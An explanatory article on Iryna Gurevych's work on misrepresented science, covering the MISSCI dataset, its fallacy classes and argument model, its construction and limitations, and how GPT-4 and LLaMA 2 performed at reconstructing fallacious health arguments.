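# Iryna Gurevych and MISSCI: fallacies in misrepresented science

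## Who is Iryna Gurevych, and why does she study misrepresented science?

Iryna Gurevych is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. She comes from Vinnytsia, Ukraine, where she studied English and German linguistics, and she took her doctorate in computational linguistics in Germany. She has taught and done research at the Technical University of Darmstadt since 2007, according to TU Darmstadt's *Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, and she founded and directs its Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab. In 2023 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's international scientific society. She and Nils Reimers developed Sentence-BERT (2019), a method for comparing the meaning of sentences across very large collections of text. According to TU Darmstadt's *Iryna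 Gurevych receives Milner Award and delivers Milner Prize Lecture* (2025), she gave the Royal Society's Milner Lecture in London in November 2025 and was the first NLP researcher to win the accompanying award.

Part of her lab's work deals with false health claims that cite real research. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, collected such claims into a dataset of the same name and tested language models on them. The cited studies are called misrepresented publications because they do not support the claims they are cited to prove. The first author, Max Glockner, is a researcher in Gurevych's lab. Gurevych's other co-authors are Yufang Hou of IBM Research in Ireland and Preslav Nakov of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where Gurevych is an adjunct professor.

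A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Handschuh notes in *Grosse Sprachmodelle* that this simple exercise produces complex abilities such as summarising. A fallacy is an error of reasoning in which the conclusion does not follow, even if the premises are true. Gurevych gave a textbook example in *Facts n’ Fiction*, a 2025 lecture at the Dutch research institute CWI: hydrogen is not wet, oxygen is not wet, therefore water is not wet. Automated fact-checking is software that retrieves evidence for a claim and predicts whether the evidence supports or refutes it. To check the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, such a system searches a trusted source, finds a sentence naming Canberra, and returns the verdict "false". Some systems also write a justification.

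### The missing counter-evidence

The Sydney example works because somebody had already written down the right answer. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) asked whether the same procedure could refute the false claims that professional fact-checkers deal with. Their opening case is a claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine might kill 500,000 sharks. If that were true, reporters would probably have covered it. Since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish a document stating that vaccine production doesn't kill sharks. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, instead found out why people were making the claim. The claim relied on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

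Glockner and his co-authors use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that makes a claim impossible, regardless of who made the claim or why. Where none exists, a fact-checker needs what they call a "source guarantee", the assurance that a piece of evidence is, or refers to, what the claimant relied on. Their example is a claim, based on tax legislation, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The legislation does not deny any spying, so it counts against the claim only if the fact-checker knows that the claimant relied on it. It is then enough to show that the claim does not follow from the legislation.

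To find out how common this is, the three authors drew 100 false claims at random from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, and read the full article on each. They set aside 25 that involved scam pages, imposter messages or the analysis of images. For the other 75, they identified the main way the fact-checkers had refuted each claim.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
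|---|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 | 26.7% |
| Evidence against the claimant's source or reasoning | 35 | 46.7% |
| Showing that the claimant's source is not credible (satire, for instance) | 14 | 18.7% |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1.3% |

The fact-checkers refuted about a quarter of the claims (26.7%) by direct contradiction, the only thing that standard fact-checking software looks for. For 49 of the 75 claims (65.3%), they had to go back to the claimant's source. The sample is small, and sampling error alone could move the 26.7% by some ten percentage points either way. Sorting the claims also took judgement, since fact-checkers often combine several strategies, although two authors agreed on nine out of ten claims in a pilot. The exact share is therefore less certain than the finding that direct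 contradiction covers only a minority of these claims.

Even in that minority, some claims are not easy to refute. One was that illegal immigration was on nobody's mind until Donald Trump raised it when announcing his candidacy. Counter-evidence exists, but a system would have to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

Glockner and colleagues describe a circular problem in using software to find a claimant's source. Retrieval systems search for text that bears on what the claim states. A page about where squalene comes from does not contradict a claim about vaccines and sharks, and nothing in its wording marks it as the basis of that claim. Recognising it as the basis would already require information about how the claim went wrong, which is what the system was supposed to find.

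Systems that researchers had trained on real false claims predicted verdicts largely by using evidence from fact-checks that had already been published. Once fact-checkers publish an article, it becomes counter-evidence to the claim, and other sites copy it. A dataset builder who later runs the claim through a search engine collects those pages too. The three authors surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets and found that six contained no real-world misinformation. In each of the other ten, the evidence was too weak to justify the verdict, or it had leaked from a finished fact-check, or both.

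They measured the leak in MultiFC, a large collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Of its 16,244 false claims, 11,267 (69.7%) had evidence that came from a fact-checking article or discussed the verdict. They detected these by searching for web addresses and phrases that indicate a leak. Because this search could miss some leaks, they also read 100 of the claims in which it had found none. They found leaked evidence for 32 of these, and refuting evidence that was not leaked for only 15.

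They then trained BERT, an early language model that is small by present standards, to predict the verdict from the evidence snippets without seeing the claim. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.2 out of 100 where the evidence had leaked and 23.0 where it had not. The gap on Snopes was smaller, 67.6 against 53.7, but most Snopes verdicts are "false", so a model can score well there by guessing "false".

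A current model would probably do better than BERT on the clean claims, but the argument does not depend much on the model, since no system can retrieve a document that nobody has written. A more serious limit is that the claims are ones that two American organisations thought worth checking, in a country with plentiful official records. The paper does not extend its findings to other kinds of misinformation.

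They proposed that software work as journalists do, starting from the claimant's reasons. They added that once a system knows the source, it could take on reasoning tasks such as detecting fallacies. With misrepresented science, the hard step of finding the source is unnecessary because the claimant names it. In the MISSCI paper, Glockner and colleagues assume that the study appears next to the claim as its "proof", as when someone cites an experiment on cell cultures to show that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The software can then check whether the claim follows from the study, which is a much narrower problem than misinformation as a whole.

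### What a debunking has to explain

Gurevych wants such software to do more than give a correct verdict. In the abstract of an April 2024 talk at MBZUAI, *Towards Real-world Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Gurevych (2024) listed three questions that an effective response to misinformation must answer: why people believed the claim, why it is false, and why the alternative explanation is correct. For the shark claim, the answers would be that squalene does come from sharks, that the vaccines do not contain it, and that manufacturers therefore do not need sharks to make them.

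In her 2025 slides, Gurevych credits these questions to *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 22 researchers in all. The handbook's advice is based on what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which people keep using false information after they have accepted a correction. Someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, and later learns that this was wrong, may still avoid the restaurant. Just labeling the information "false" does little to prevent this, so the handbook recommends explaining both why it seemed right and why it is wrong. Gurevych places most research on automated fact-checking under only one of the questions, what makes the claim false, and calls the other questions very important but less studied.

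Why people believe a claim matters most when a study is involved. In the April 2024 abstract, Gurevych wrote that people's beliefs often depend less on the claim and the reasoning than on credible content that makes the claim look reliable. Her first example of such content was scientific publications.

*Misplaced trust* (O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments that support this, with online samples of between 382 and 605 Americans. In the first, everyone read an article claiming that a government laboratory had created the fictional "Valza Virus" and covered it up. One version cited scientists at prominent universities and their studies, and the other cited activists. Participants then voted on whether to send the article to a class of students and rated how much they believed it. Across the experiments, people who trusted science were more likely to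 believe and pass on the false claims when these came with scientific references. Reminding participants of the value of critical evaluation lowered their belief in the claims, while reminding them of the value of trusting science did not.

The studies in these articles were made up, so a suspicious reader who looked for them would have found nothing. A reader who looks up a misrepresented publication finds a real paper, part of which fits the claim. That is probably even more persuasive, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it.

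In interviews for *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, many older adults accepted false health claims simply because they came with scientific evidence, and very few noticed that the evidence did not fit. One who did notice was considering the claim that eating cashews is equivalent to taking Prozac. This participant reasoned that cashews probably contain the compound, but not enough of it to affect depression. The participant accepted the cited fact but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Doing so requires knowledge that the claim does not supply, which is why Gurevych regards this type of misinformation as especially dangerous. She told MBZUAI, her university in Abu Dhabi, that non-experts find it hard to debunk (*Combatting the spread of scientific falsehoods with NLP*, 2024).

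### What Gurevych has said about language models

Some of her public comments on language models are general. In July 2023 her university's magazine interviewed her about ChatGPT and similar programs under the headline "Currently more risk than real benefit", according to TU Darmstadt's *We should encourage the most careful and responsible use of data* (2023). The journal of the DAAD, the German Academic Exchange Service, published another interview on 5 May 2025, in which she discusses the models' effects on society and why people who work with them need critical thinking, according to the lab's summary, TU Darmstadt's *Large language models are becoming our everyday companions* (2025). In November 2025 she told MBZUAI (2025) that experts will not adopt language models unless they can build the solution together with the system. In September 2026 she argued in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine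 Zeitung* that science will become "AI first". According to TU Darmstadt's *Press coverage*, she concluded that whether responsibility stays with people will depend on how far they can verify and control these systems.

Her statements about misrepresented science are more specific. In the MBZUAI interview of 5 September 2024, Gurevych said that language models were "not at the stage yet" where they could deal accurately with reasoning of this complexity. In her abstract for that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Towards Real-World Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, she credits the models with a "strong ability" to reconstruct, and so explain, fallacious arguments based on scientific publications. But she also reports the "concerning observation" that they tend to support false scientific claims when fallacious reasoning accompanies them.

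The interview and the abstract give different impressions of what language models can do, though they need not conflict. Given the relevant facts, a model might write a plausible version of the bad argument, yet still misname the error or accept the argument in another context. By her 2025 CWI lecture, Gurevych was emphasizing the weakness. She wrote in her closing slides that language models have "limited critical reasoning abilities" with fallacious scientific arguments, and that they tend to accept false claims based on misrepresented publications. The second point comes from *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind MissciPlus, the 2025 extension of MISSCI.

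All of these statements can be checked against experimental results. The models behind those she made in 2024 and 2025 were mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none was newer than 2024. Whether the experiments on those models support her statements is a separate question from whether the models people use now have the same weaknesses.

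## How does MISSCI turn a false claim into an argument that can be checked?

By May 2020, several websites claimed that hydroxychloroquine, a derivative of the malaria drug chloroquine, cured COVID-19. As proof they cited *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread* (Vincent et al., 2005). Vincent and colleagues had treated monkey cells with chloroquine before or after exposing them to the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. Low concentrations of the drug halved the infection, and high ones reduced it by more than 90%.

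Glockner and colleagues use the false claim "hydroxychloroquine is a cure for COVID-19" as their main example. They start with the accurate premise, the true statement about the study on which the claim builds. Here, it is that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection. They then add the publication context, other content from the study that shows why the claim does not follow. The researchers used only cell cultures, and they studied SARS-CoV-1, whereas SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19. Each of these two facts exposes a reasoning gap, a place where the study's content fails to support the claim. Reaching the claim anyway requires bridging each gap with an unstated false assumption, the fallacious premise. Each fallacious premise belongs to a fallacy class, one of nine types of error.

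| | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publication context | The study used cell cultures | The study used SARS-CoV-1 |
| Fallacious premise | The results carry over to humans, because the human body consists of cells | The two viruses are so alike that a drug against one works against the other |
| Fallacy class | Fallacy of composition | False equivalence |

Both gaps come from a fact-check, Science Feedback's *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness*. Its reviewers explained that the two viruses share only 79% of their genetic sequence, and that chloroquine had already failed against Ebola and influenza in living animals and against chikungunya in patients. They also noted that the 2005 study tested chloroquine, not hydroxychloroquine. This could count as a third gap, but the published example leaves it out.

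### The formal model

In a sound argument, a set of accurate premises P supports a claim c, written P ⇒ c. For a false claim, marked with a bar, the accurate premises are not enough: P ⇏ c̄. The argument goes through only with a set of fallacious premises P̄ added:

P ∪ P̄ ⇒ c̄

In MISSCI, P contains exactly one accurate premise, p₀. Glockner and colleagues describe each gap by its publication context sᵢ, the fallacious premise p̄ᵢ and its fallacy class fᵢ. The argument supports the claim only if every gap is bridged, so refuting one fallacious premise defeats the argument. For example, even if the two coronaviruses were identical, a result in cell cultures would not establish a cure in people.

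The model adapts a method that John Cook, Peter Ellerton and David Kinkead published in 2018 for taking apart climate misinformation. They required arguments to be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee the conclusion. Glockner and colleagues considered that unrealistic for empirical research, because no experiment guarantees a general conclusion and even the best-supported medical claims would have gaps. They therefore read the arrow as strong inductive support, so the premises must support the claim well but need not guarantee it.

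This change makes it important to decide which evidence counts. New facts can't make a valid deductive argument invalid, but they can badly weaken an inductive one. "Chloroquine reduced infection of the coronavirus" gives some support to the claim of a cure, but much less once the reader knows about the cell cultures. Glockner and colleagues therefore adopt the principle of total evidence, which requires an inductive argument to take into account all the relevant evidence available. For MISSCI, that means all the relevant content of the cited study.

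As a result, the reconstructed fallacy may differ from the claimant's own mistake. Someone who skimmed the 2005 paper might have missed that the experiments used cell cultures. Overlooking a relevant fact like this is a fallacy of exclusion. MISSCI would still record a fallacy of composition, because a person who had read everything relevant in the study could reach the claim only by assuming that what happens in cells also happens in humans. The reconstruction therefore tests whether the study supports the claim, without guessing what anyone was thinking. It can't settle whether the claim is false. Glockner and colleagues write that a fact-checker must consult other sources and experts for that.

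Glockner and colleagues base the task they set for language models, argument reconstruction, directly on their argument model. For each gap, the language model receives the claim, the accurate premise and one publication context. It must write the fallacious premise and name its class, and it may give several ranked answers. The instructions say that the second premise casts doubt on the conclusion, so the language model does not have to detect or locate the problem. It also works from short paraphrases of the study; only MissciPlus added links to the original passages. Glockner and colleagues deliberately did not ask for a verdict on the claim because they preferred to leave that to the user.

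### The nine fallacy classes

The definitions come from Cook and his co-authors and from Bo Bennett's *Logically Fallacious*, a collection of more than 300 fallacies. Most of the examples below are textbook ones, but the one for the biased sample fallacy is adapted from a premise the annotators wrote for a real claim.

| Fallacy class | Error | Logical form or example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Relying on a word or phrase with more than one meaning | Feathers are light and light things are not dark, so no feather is dark |
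| False equivalence | Treating two things as equal because they share a trait | X and Y share trait A, so they behave alike |
| Fallacy of composition | Assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse | A is part of B and has property X, so B has it too |
| Hasty generalization | Drawing a conclusion from too small a sample | My father smoked heavily and lived to 69, so smoking isn't so bad |
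| Biased sample fallacy | Drawing a conclusion from an unrepresentative sample | Elderly people are people, so a finding about fluoride in the elderly holds for everyone |
| Causal oversimplification | Inferring a cause because two things occur together, or assuming that an outcome has only one cause | A regularly occurs with B, so A causes B |
| False dilemma | Presenting two options when there are others, or when both could hold | Either X or Y is true |
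| Impossible expectations | Rejecting a realistic solution because it is imperfect | Seat belts are a bad idea, since people still die in crashes |
| Fallacy of exclusion | Ignoring relevant evidence against the conclusion | Evidence A supports the claim and B opposes it, so the speaker presents only A |

The annotators began with twelve fallacy classes. Glockner and colleagues later merged three pairs of classes because they were too similar or the fact-checks contained too little information to tell them apart. They left out personal attacks, straw men and appeals to emotion, which are common in other fallacy datasets, because these do not draw a conclusion from credible evidence.

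The boundaries between the remaining classes are still loose, as a second example shows. A 2021 laboratory study reported that the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 inhibits the repair of damaged DNA. The false claim is that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. The publication context is that the experiments used the virus's spike protein. Vaccines lead the body to make a slightly modified version, according to Science Feedback's *Natural News, others jump to conclusions unsupported by the study they cite*.

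One way to bridge the gap is to speak of "the spike protein" as if there were only one, which is ambiguity. Another is to recognise two proteins but assume they behave alike, which is false equivalence. Glockner and colleagues call such alternatives interchangeable fallacies, and they accept any of the recorded classes as a correct answer for the gap. Without that rule, a model could lose marks for choosing one of two equally reasonable descriptions. *MAFALDA*, a benchmark that combines earlier fallacy datasets, addresses the same difficulty with an annotation scheme and a scoring method for subjective labels.

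### How the dataset was built

Glockner and colleagues used articles from HealthFeedback, the health section of the non-profit Science Feedback, which works with scientists to review medical claims. They collected 527 articles published up to January 2023 and picked out 8,695 links to scientific publishers, government sites and similar sources. Annotators found 208 links, in 150 articles, to studies that a false or misleading claim had misrepresented. Most of the other links pointed to unrelated material, and some led to studies that a claimant could have misused but had not.

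The annotators were three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics. At least two of them independently reconstructed the argument behind each link. They had to support every part with a statement from the fact-check but did not have to read the study. In the accurate premise, they included whatever made the claim more plausible and left out whatever weakened it. This is why the chloroquine example uses the vague phrase "the coronavirus" and leaves the name of the virus to the publication context.

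They could also add a true background fact where necessary. For example, the claim that cucumber kills lung cancer cells is based on a finding about a single compound, and the claim makes no sense to a reader who does not know that cucumbers contain that compound.

The most experienced annotator merged the versions, and one of the paper's authors checked each result. Some of the 208 links led to the same study, which left 193 distinct arguments. The team could not reconstruct seven of these and discarded two more. The final dataset has 184 arguments with 435 reasoning gaps, between one and five per argument. It has 550 fallacies because some gaps have several interchangeable fallacies. In the MissciPlus paper, Glockner and colleagues say MISSCI has 208 claims, but that is the number of links before reconstruction.

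Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a link pointed to a misrepresented publication, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.728 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One person therefore labeled most of the links alone. In the pilot, however, a single annotator caught only 78.3% of the links that at least one of two annotators had marked, so the dataset probably misses some cases.

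For fallacy classes, alpha was 0.520, about the same as in comparable projects. This figure covers the 253 gaps that at least two annotators had found. It counts interchangeable classes as disagreements, so part of the disagreement is harmless. Still, trained annotators who read the same explanation of the same flaw often assigned it different classes.

The annotators also did not always find the same flaws. In the 70 arguments that all three completed, each person found on average 72.5% of the gaps in the merged version. The true share may be lower, since a gap that all three missed isn't counted. Many of the other arguments had only two annotators. Glockner and colleagues accept that the list of gaps is incomplete but expect it to include the most serious ones, because the fact-checkers emphasized them. This matters for judging a model, because the model might describe a real flaw that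 the dataset doesn't contain.

### Weak points in the design

Every publication context contains something that undermines the claim, so a fallacy of exclusion could apply to almost any gap. This makes exclusion the least informative class. Glockner and colleagues told the annotators to prefer more specific classes, but exclusion was still the most common.

Exclusion is sometimes the right label. For example, the claim that spike proteins from RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels cites a study whose authors concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage. Reaching the claim requires ignoring their conclusion. In other cases, exclusion is a fallback for flaws that fit no other class. The claim that the effectiveness of Pfizer's vaccine fell from 100% to 20% relies on infection figures and omits the high protection against severe disease. That could be exclusion, or a false equivalence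 between mild and severe illness. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the class is clear only when the premise is written out.

Most of the arguments concern COVID-19, although the collection covers 2014 to 2022. A model that performs well on them may simply match what scientists believed during the pandemic, and the dataset will not reflect later changes in knowledge. There is also little reason to assume that claims about diet or cancer screening would contain the same mix of errors.

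MISSCI takes all its judgements about what is wrong with a claim from HealthFeedback. A second fact-checker sometimes agrees. In the PolitiFact fact-check *2005 chloroquine study had nothing to do with COVID-19*, Putterman objected to the chloroquine claim on the same two grounds, that the study was on the wrong virus and had no human subjects. Agreement is less clear for the spike-protein study. Science Feedback rated the Natural News version, which added that vaccines pave the way for cancer, "Incorrect", while PolitiFact rated a claim about the same study "Half True". The ratings may differ more because of the claims' wording than because of the fact-checkers' standards, but the verdict can depend heavily on which version of a claim a fact-checker selects.

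The formal model also assumes that the cited study is trustworthy and only the claim is at fault. For 61 of the 184 arguments, at least one annotator found a reason in the fact-check to doubt the study. Annotators marked 39 studies as flawed or criticised, 28 as preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), two as retracted and one as outdated, with some overlap. Many of these flags are mild, since journals had accepted 16 of the 28 preprints by the time of annotation and scientists also criticise plenty of sound work. Annotators agreed moderately on whether a study had any such problem (alpha = 0.577).

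The journal *Viruses* withdrew the spike-protein study on 10 May 2022. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Jiang and Mei, 2022), the first author had reported an improper experimental design, and an investigation found the results unreliable. Jiang and Mei add that the conclusions about vaccine safety lacked experimental support because the study had not examined a vaccine. According to Science Feedback, the researchers had written in the original paper that their findings underscored potential side effects of spike-based vaccines.

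So the researchers themselves were partly responsible for the leap from virus to vaccine, and the "accurate" premise of MISSCI's second main example is now in doubt. Science Feedback added the retraction to its review only on 11 January 2023, and the version reproduced in the MISSCI paper does not mention it. The gap between viral and vaccine proteins remains, but an explanation that called the study credible and criticised only the inference would mislead the reader.

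### Do fallacy labels fit real arguments?

Some philosophers would object to sorting bad arguments into classes. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) pose a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. Suppose somebody takes a homeopathic pill, feels better three days later and credits the pill. If the argument is that the pill must have worked because the improvement came after it, the argument is clearly bad, but hardly anyone argues that way. If the argument is only that the pill may have helped, people do reason like this, and often sensibly. For example, someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a wild mushroom is right to suspect the mushroom. The two inferences have the same form, so telling them apart takes background knowledge about mushrooms and homeopathy, which no fallacy label contains.

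Boudry has not moderated his view since. In an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, he argues that strong and weak arguments lie on a continuum that no rigid scheme can capture. In *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)* (Boudry, 2026), he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies when examined more closely.

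MISSCI is open to this criticism because Boudry and colleagues apply it explicitly to fallacies understood as strong inductive arguments, which is how MISSCI treats its claims. Its first main example shows how close a "fallacy" can be to good reasoning. Expecting a drug that stops SARS-CoV-1 to stop a related virus is a reasonable hypothesis, and Science Feedback cited a 2020 study in which chloroquine acted against SARS-CoV-2 in cell cultures. A later *Nature* paper, among Putterman's sources, reported that the drug did not inhibit infection of human lung cells. The hypothesis was worth testing, but it was a mistake to present the drug as a proven cure.

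Glockner and colleagues concede much of the point in their discussion of limitations, where they cite the 2015 paper, accept that the line between fallacious and valid reasoning is not always clear, and call generalising from observations an essential part of reasoning. As a safeguard, they included only flaws that fact-checkers had raised. Scientists who knew the context had therefore already judged that the study could not support the claim, so the annotators did not have to infer this from the argument's form. This is a good answer to the worry about students who find fallacies everywhere, but a weaker defence of the class labels. The annotators could mark a fallacy as "other", but the team later moved every such case into one of the existing classes, which was always possible because the exclusion class fits nearly everything.

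The written premise holds up better than the fallacy class. Boudry and his co-authors conclude by suggesting that critics stop accusing people of fallacies and ask what else would have to be true for the argument to work. A fallacious premise states almost exactly that. A reader who learns that the chloroquine claim assumes that people respond like cells in a dish has learned something useful, whether or not the error is called a "fallacy of composition". It is a little unfortunate, then, that the main score for the models depends on the class. A class is much easier to mark automatically than a sentence, but it is the part of the reconstruction that annotators agreed on least and that the philosophers' objection applies to most.

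### Teaching models to write bad arguments

The task requires a model to produce false reasoning, and Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors could misuse this ability. They respond that nobody can explain a fallacy without stating it, and that earlier researchers also generated misinformation to improve its detection. They present their work as likewise generating fallacies for a good purpose, in a controlled setting.

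That justification rests on purpose and precedent, and they did not measure the risk. The risk is probably small for the claims in the dataset, which were already circulating without a model's help. Spelling out the hidden assumption also tends to make an argument less convincing. Boudry and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a sophistry, once forced into a distinct form, often needs no further exposure. Mill was thinking of human audiences, though, and if Gurevych is right about language models, a model might still be persuaded by a premise that would put off a careful reader.

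## How well do language models name and explain the fallacies?

Glockner and colleagues gave the reconstruction task to OpenAI's GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2. Both models date from 2023 and are several generations old, so their scores are a historical baseline and don't show what models can do today. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models had instructions but no training on examples of the task.

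Each prompt presented the argument with a blank in place of the fallacious premise and explained the nine fallacy classes using definitions, logical forms, textbook examples or a combination of these.

The team chose the wording of the prompts by testing only LLaMA 2 on 30 arguments, with 72 reasoning gaps. The other 154 arguments, with 363 gaps, formed the test set. GPT-4 received only the two kinds of prompt that had worked best for LLaMA 2, one with definitions and one with logical forms. GPT-4 might have scored higher with prompts chosen to suit it.

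### Scores on the full task

The main score, P@1, is the share of gaps for which the model's first-ranked class matches any recorded class. Arg@1 is the share of arguments in which the first-ranked class is correct for at least one gap.

Suppose a model correctly answers "fallacy of composition" for the cell-culture gap in the chloroquine argument but wrongly answers "hasty generalization" for the gap between the two viruses. Under P@1, the model has one correct gap out of two, but under Arg@1 the whole argument is a success, because refuting one necessary premise is enough to defeat it.

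| | P@1 | Arg@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.317 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4, logical forms | 0.292 | 0.526 |
| LLaMA 2, definitions | 0.223 | 0.416 |
| Random choice of class | 0.131 | 0.264 |

When given definitions, GPT-4 named a correct class for 115 of the 363 gaps and got at least one right in 88 of the 154 arguments. That is clearly better than LLaMA 2 or random choice. Neither score depends on the premise the model wrote, so an argument can count as a success under Arg@1 even if the explanation is nonsense.

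Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) counted 125 fallacies of exclusion among the 454 fallacies in the test set. If no gap lists this class twice, a program that always answered "fallacy of exclusion", without analysing the argument, would be right for 125 of 363 gaps, a P@1 of 0.344. That is slightly higher than GPT-4's score. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4 had no information about how often each class occurred. Still, a P@1 of about 0.3 is weak evidence that a model can recognise what is wrong with an argument.

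Glockner and colleagues also tried counting an answer as correct if any of the model's top few classes was right. Allowing three classes nearly doubled GPT-4's accuracy. With six allowed, GPT-4 got at least one gap right in 89.0% of the arguments, compared with 59.7% for LLaMA 2. Random guessing would also score 89% on this measure for arguments with two gaps, because six different guesses out of nine classes would include the right one two times in three. The average argument has 2.4 gaps.

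The choice between definitions, logical forms and examples in the prompt made little detectable difference. LLaMA 2's P@1 ranged from 0.193 to 0.223 across six combinations, a difference of 11 gaps out of 363. Definitions and logical forms together had done best during tuning, at 0.361, but scored 0.196 on the test set. The 72 gaps used for tuning were evidently too few to choose a prompt reliably, and I would not read much into the finding that definitions alone worked best.

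### Naming a fallacy when the premise is supplied

In an easier version of the task, the models received the annotators' fallacious premise and only had to classify it, though the marking was stricter because only the class of that particular premise counted. GPT-4's best accuracy was 77.1% and LLaMA 2's was 64.5%, both with logical forms and examples in the prompt. (MBZUAI gives 66% for LLaMA 2, which does not match the paper.) Even when the prompt gave only the names of the nine classes, LLaMA 2 reached 49.3%.

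With the definitions prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 31.7% to 73.8% when it was given the premise, so it could apply the fallacy classes fairly well. It had more trouble identifying the false assumption that connects the study to the claim, or at least the one the annotators had in mind.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the annotators' wording, because they had to write each premise to fit its class. In the chloroquine argument, one premise follows the logical form of false equivalence by stating that both viruses are coronaviruses and can therefore be treated the same way. The models' own premises were less clear-cut. When GPT-4 classified its own premises, it chose the same class as before only 61% of the time. LLaMA 2 did so between 19% and 55% of the time, depending on the prompt.

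Both models most often confused ambiguity with false equivalence, the pair the annotators also found hardest to separate. GPT-4 also often confused biased samples with hasty generalization. Glockner and colleagues suggest it learned this from online discussions, where people use "hasty generalization" for both.

### What human judges made of the premises

Glockner and colleagues evaluated 240 of the premises the models had written, 60 for each of four combinations of model and prompt. In each group of 60, the model had named a correct fallacy class for 30 premises and a wrong one for the other 30. Without knowing which model or prompt had produced a premise, the judges assessed whether it was applicable, meaning that it would bridge the reasoning gap, and whether it matched the class the model had given it.

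Wrong answers were more common in the full results than in this half-and-half sample, so the two halves need different weights. If h is the share of outputs that the judges approved in each half, the estimate for all outputs is

s = P@1 × h(correct class) + (1 − P@1) × h(wrong class)

For GPT-4 with definitions, the judges found 25 of 30 premises applicable where the class was correct and 18 of 30 where it was wrong. The estimate is 0.317 × 25/30 + 0.683 × 18/30 = 0.674. Applying the same formula to the other counts gives these results:

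| | Applicable, class correct | Applicable, class wrong | Applicable, all outputs | Applicable and fits the model's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, logical forms | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-4, definitions | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 67% | 48% |
| LLaMA 2, definitions | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 16% | 13% |
| LLaMA 2, logical forms | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9% | 6% |

The preprint of the MISSCI paper gives higher totals for applicable premises in three of the four rows (0.867, 0.233 and 0.167). These are the shares among outputs with a correct class (26/30, 7/30 and 5/30), so it looks as if the weighting step was missed. Three of the totals in the last column also differ slightly from what the counts imply. These differences don't change the ranking of the models. Glockner and colleagues published their human analysis with the dataset, so others can check it.

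GPT-4 was much better at writing premises than at classifying fallacies. When its prompt included logical forms, about five in six of its premises would have bridged the gap, but its first-ranked class was correct for fewer than three gaps in ten (P@1). In roughly a third of its outputs, it wrote an applicable premise but gave it a label that did not fit. LLaMA 2 often just repeated parts of the input, although most of the prompts included an instruction not to.

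The "strong ability" that Gurevych (2024) reported therefore fairly describes GPT-4's premises, but not LLaMA 2's. Her more cautious comment to MBZUAI fits both models' class scores.

### Does it help to write the premise first?

Glockner and colleagues also asked the models to name the fallacy class without writing a premise. GPT-4's P@1 fell from 0.317 to 0.267 with definitions and from 0.292 to 0.245 with logical forms. LLaMA 2's P@1 rose with all six kinds of prompt, for example from 0.223 to 0.248 with definitions.

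Language models often answer more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, but writing out a premise probably helps only if the premise is good. GPT-4's premise gave it something definite to classify. LLaMA 2's premise usually restated the input, which added no information and may have interfered with its classification.

The 60 outputs that the judges read for GPT-4 with definitions partly support this. In 25 of them, GPT-4 had found the same flaw in reasoning as the annotators. It named a correct class for 88% of these gaps when it wrote the premise and for 64% when it did not. For the other 35, the figures were 23% and 11%. Poor premises therefore cannot be the only reason for GPT-4's errors, because it did badly on these 35 even when it had no premise to write. When it was given the annotators' premise, it classified 79% of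 the 25 and 69% of the 35 correctly, so most of the difference between the two groups disappeared.

### Why software cannot mark the premises

Reading every premise by hand is slow, so Glockner and colleagues also tried four automatic measures for comparing a model's premise with the annotators'. METEOR mainly counts matching words. BERTScore compares meanings as a language model represents them. The other two use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One checks only whether the generated premise follows from the annotators', while the other checks both directions and keeps the higher score.

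None of the measures worked well. The two-way measure agreed best with the human judges on whether two premises express the same flaw, but its correlation was only 0.209, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in the judgements. BERTScore's correlation was 0.092, which could easily be chance. Repeating the false claim in place of a premise gave a BERTScore of 0.611, almost the same as the 0.613 for GPT-4 with logical forms, whose premises the judges liked best.

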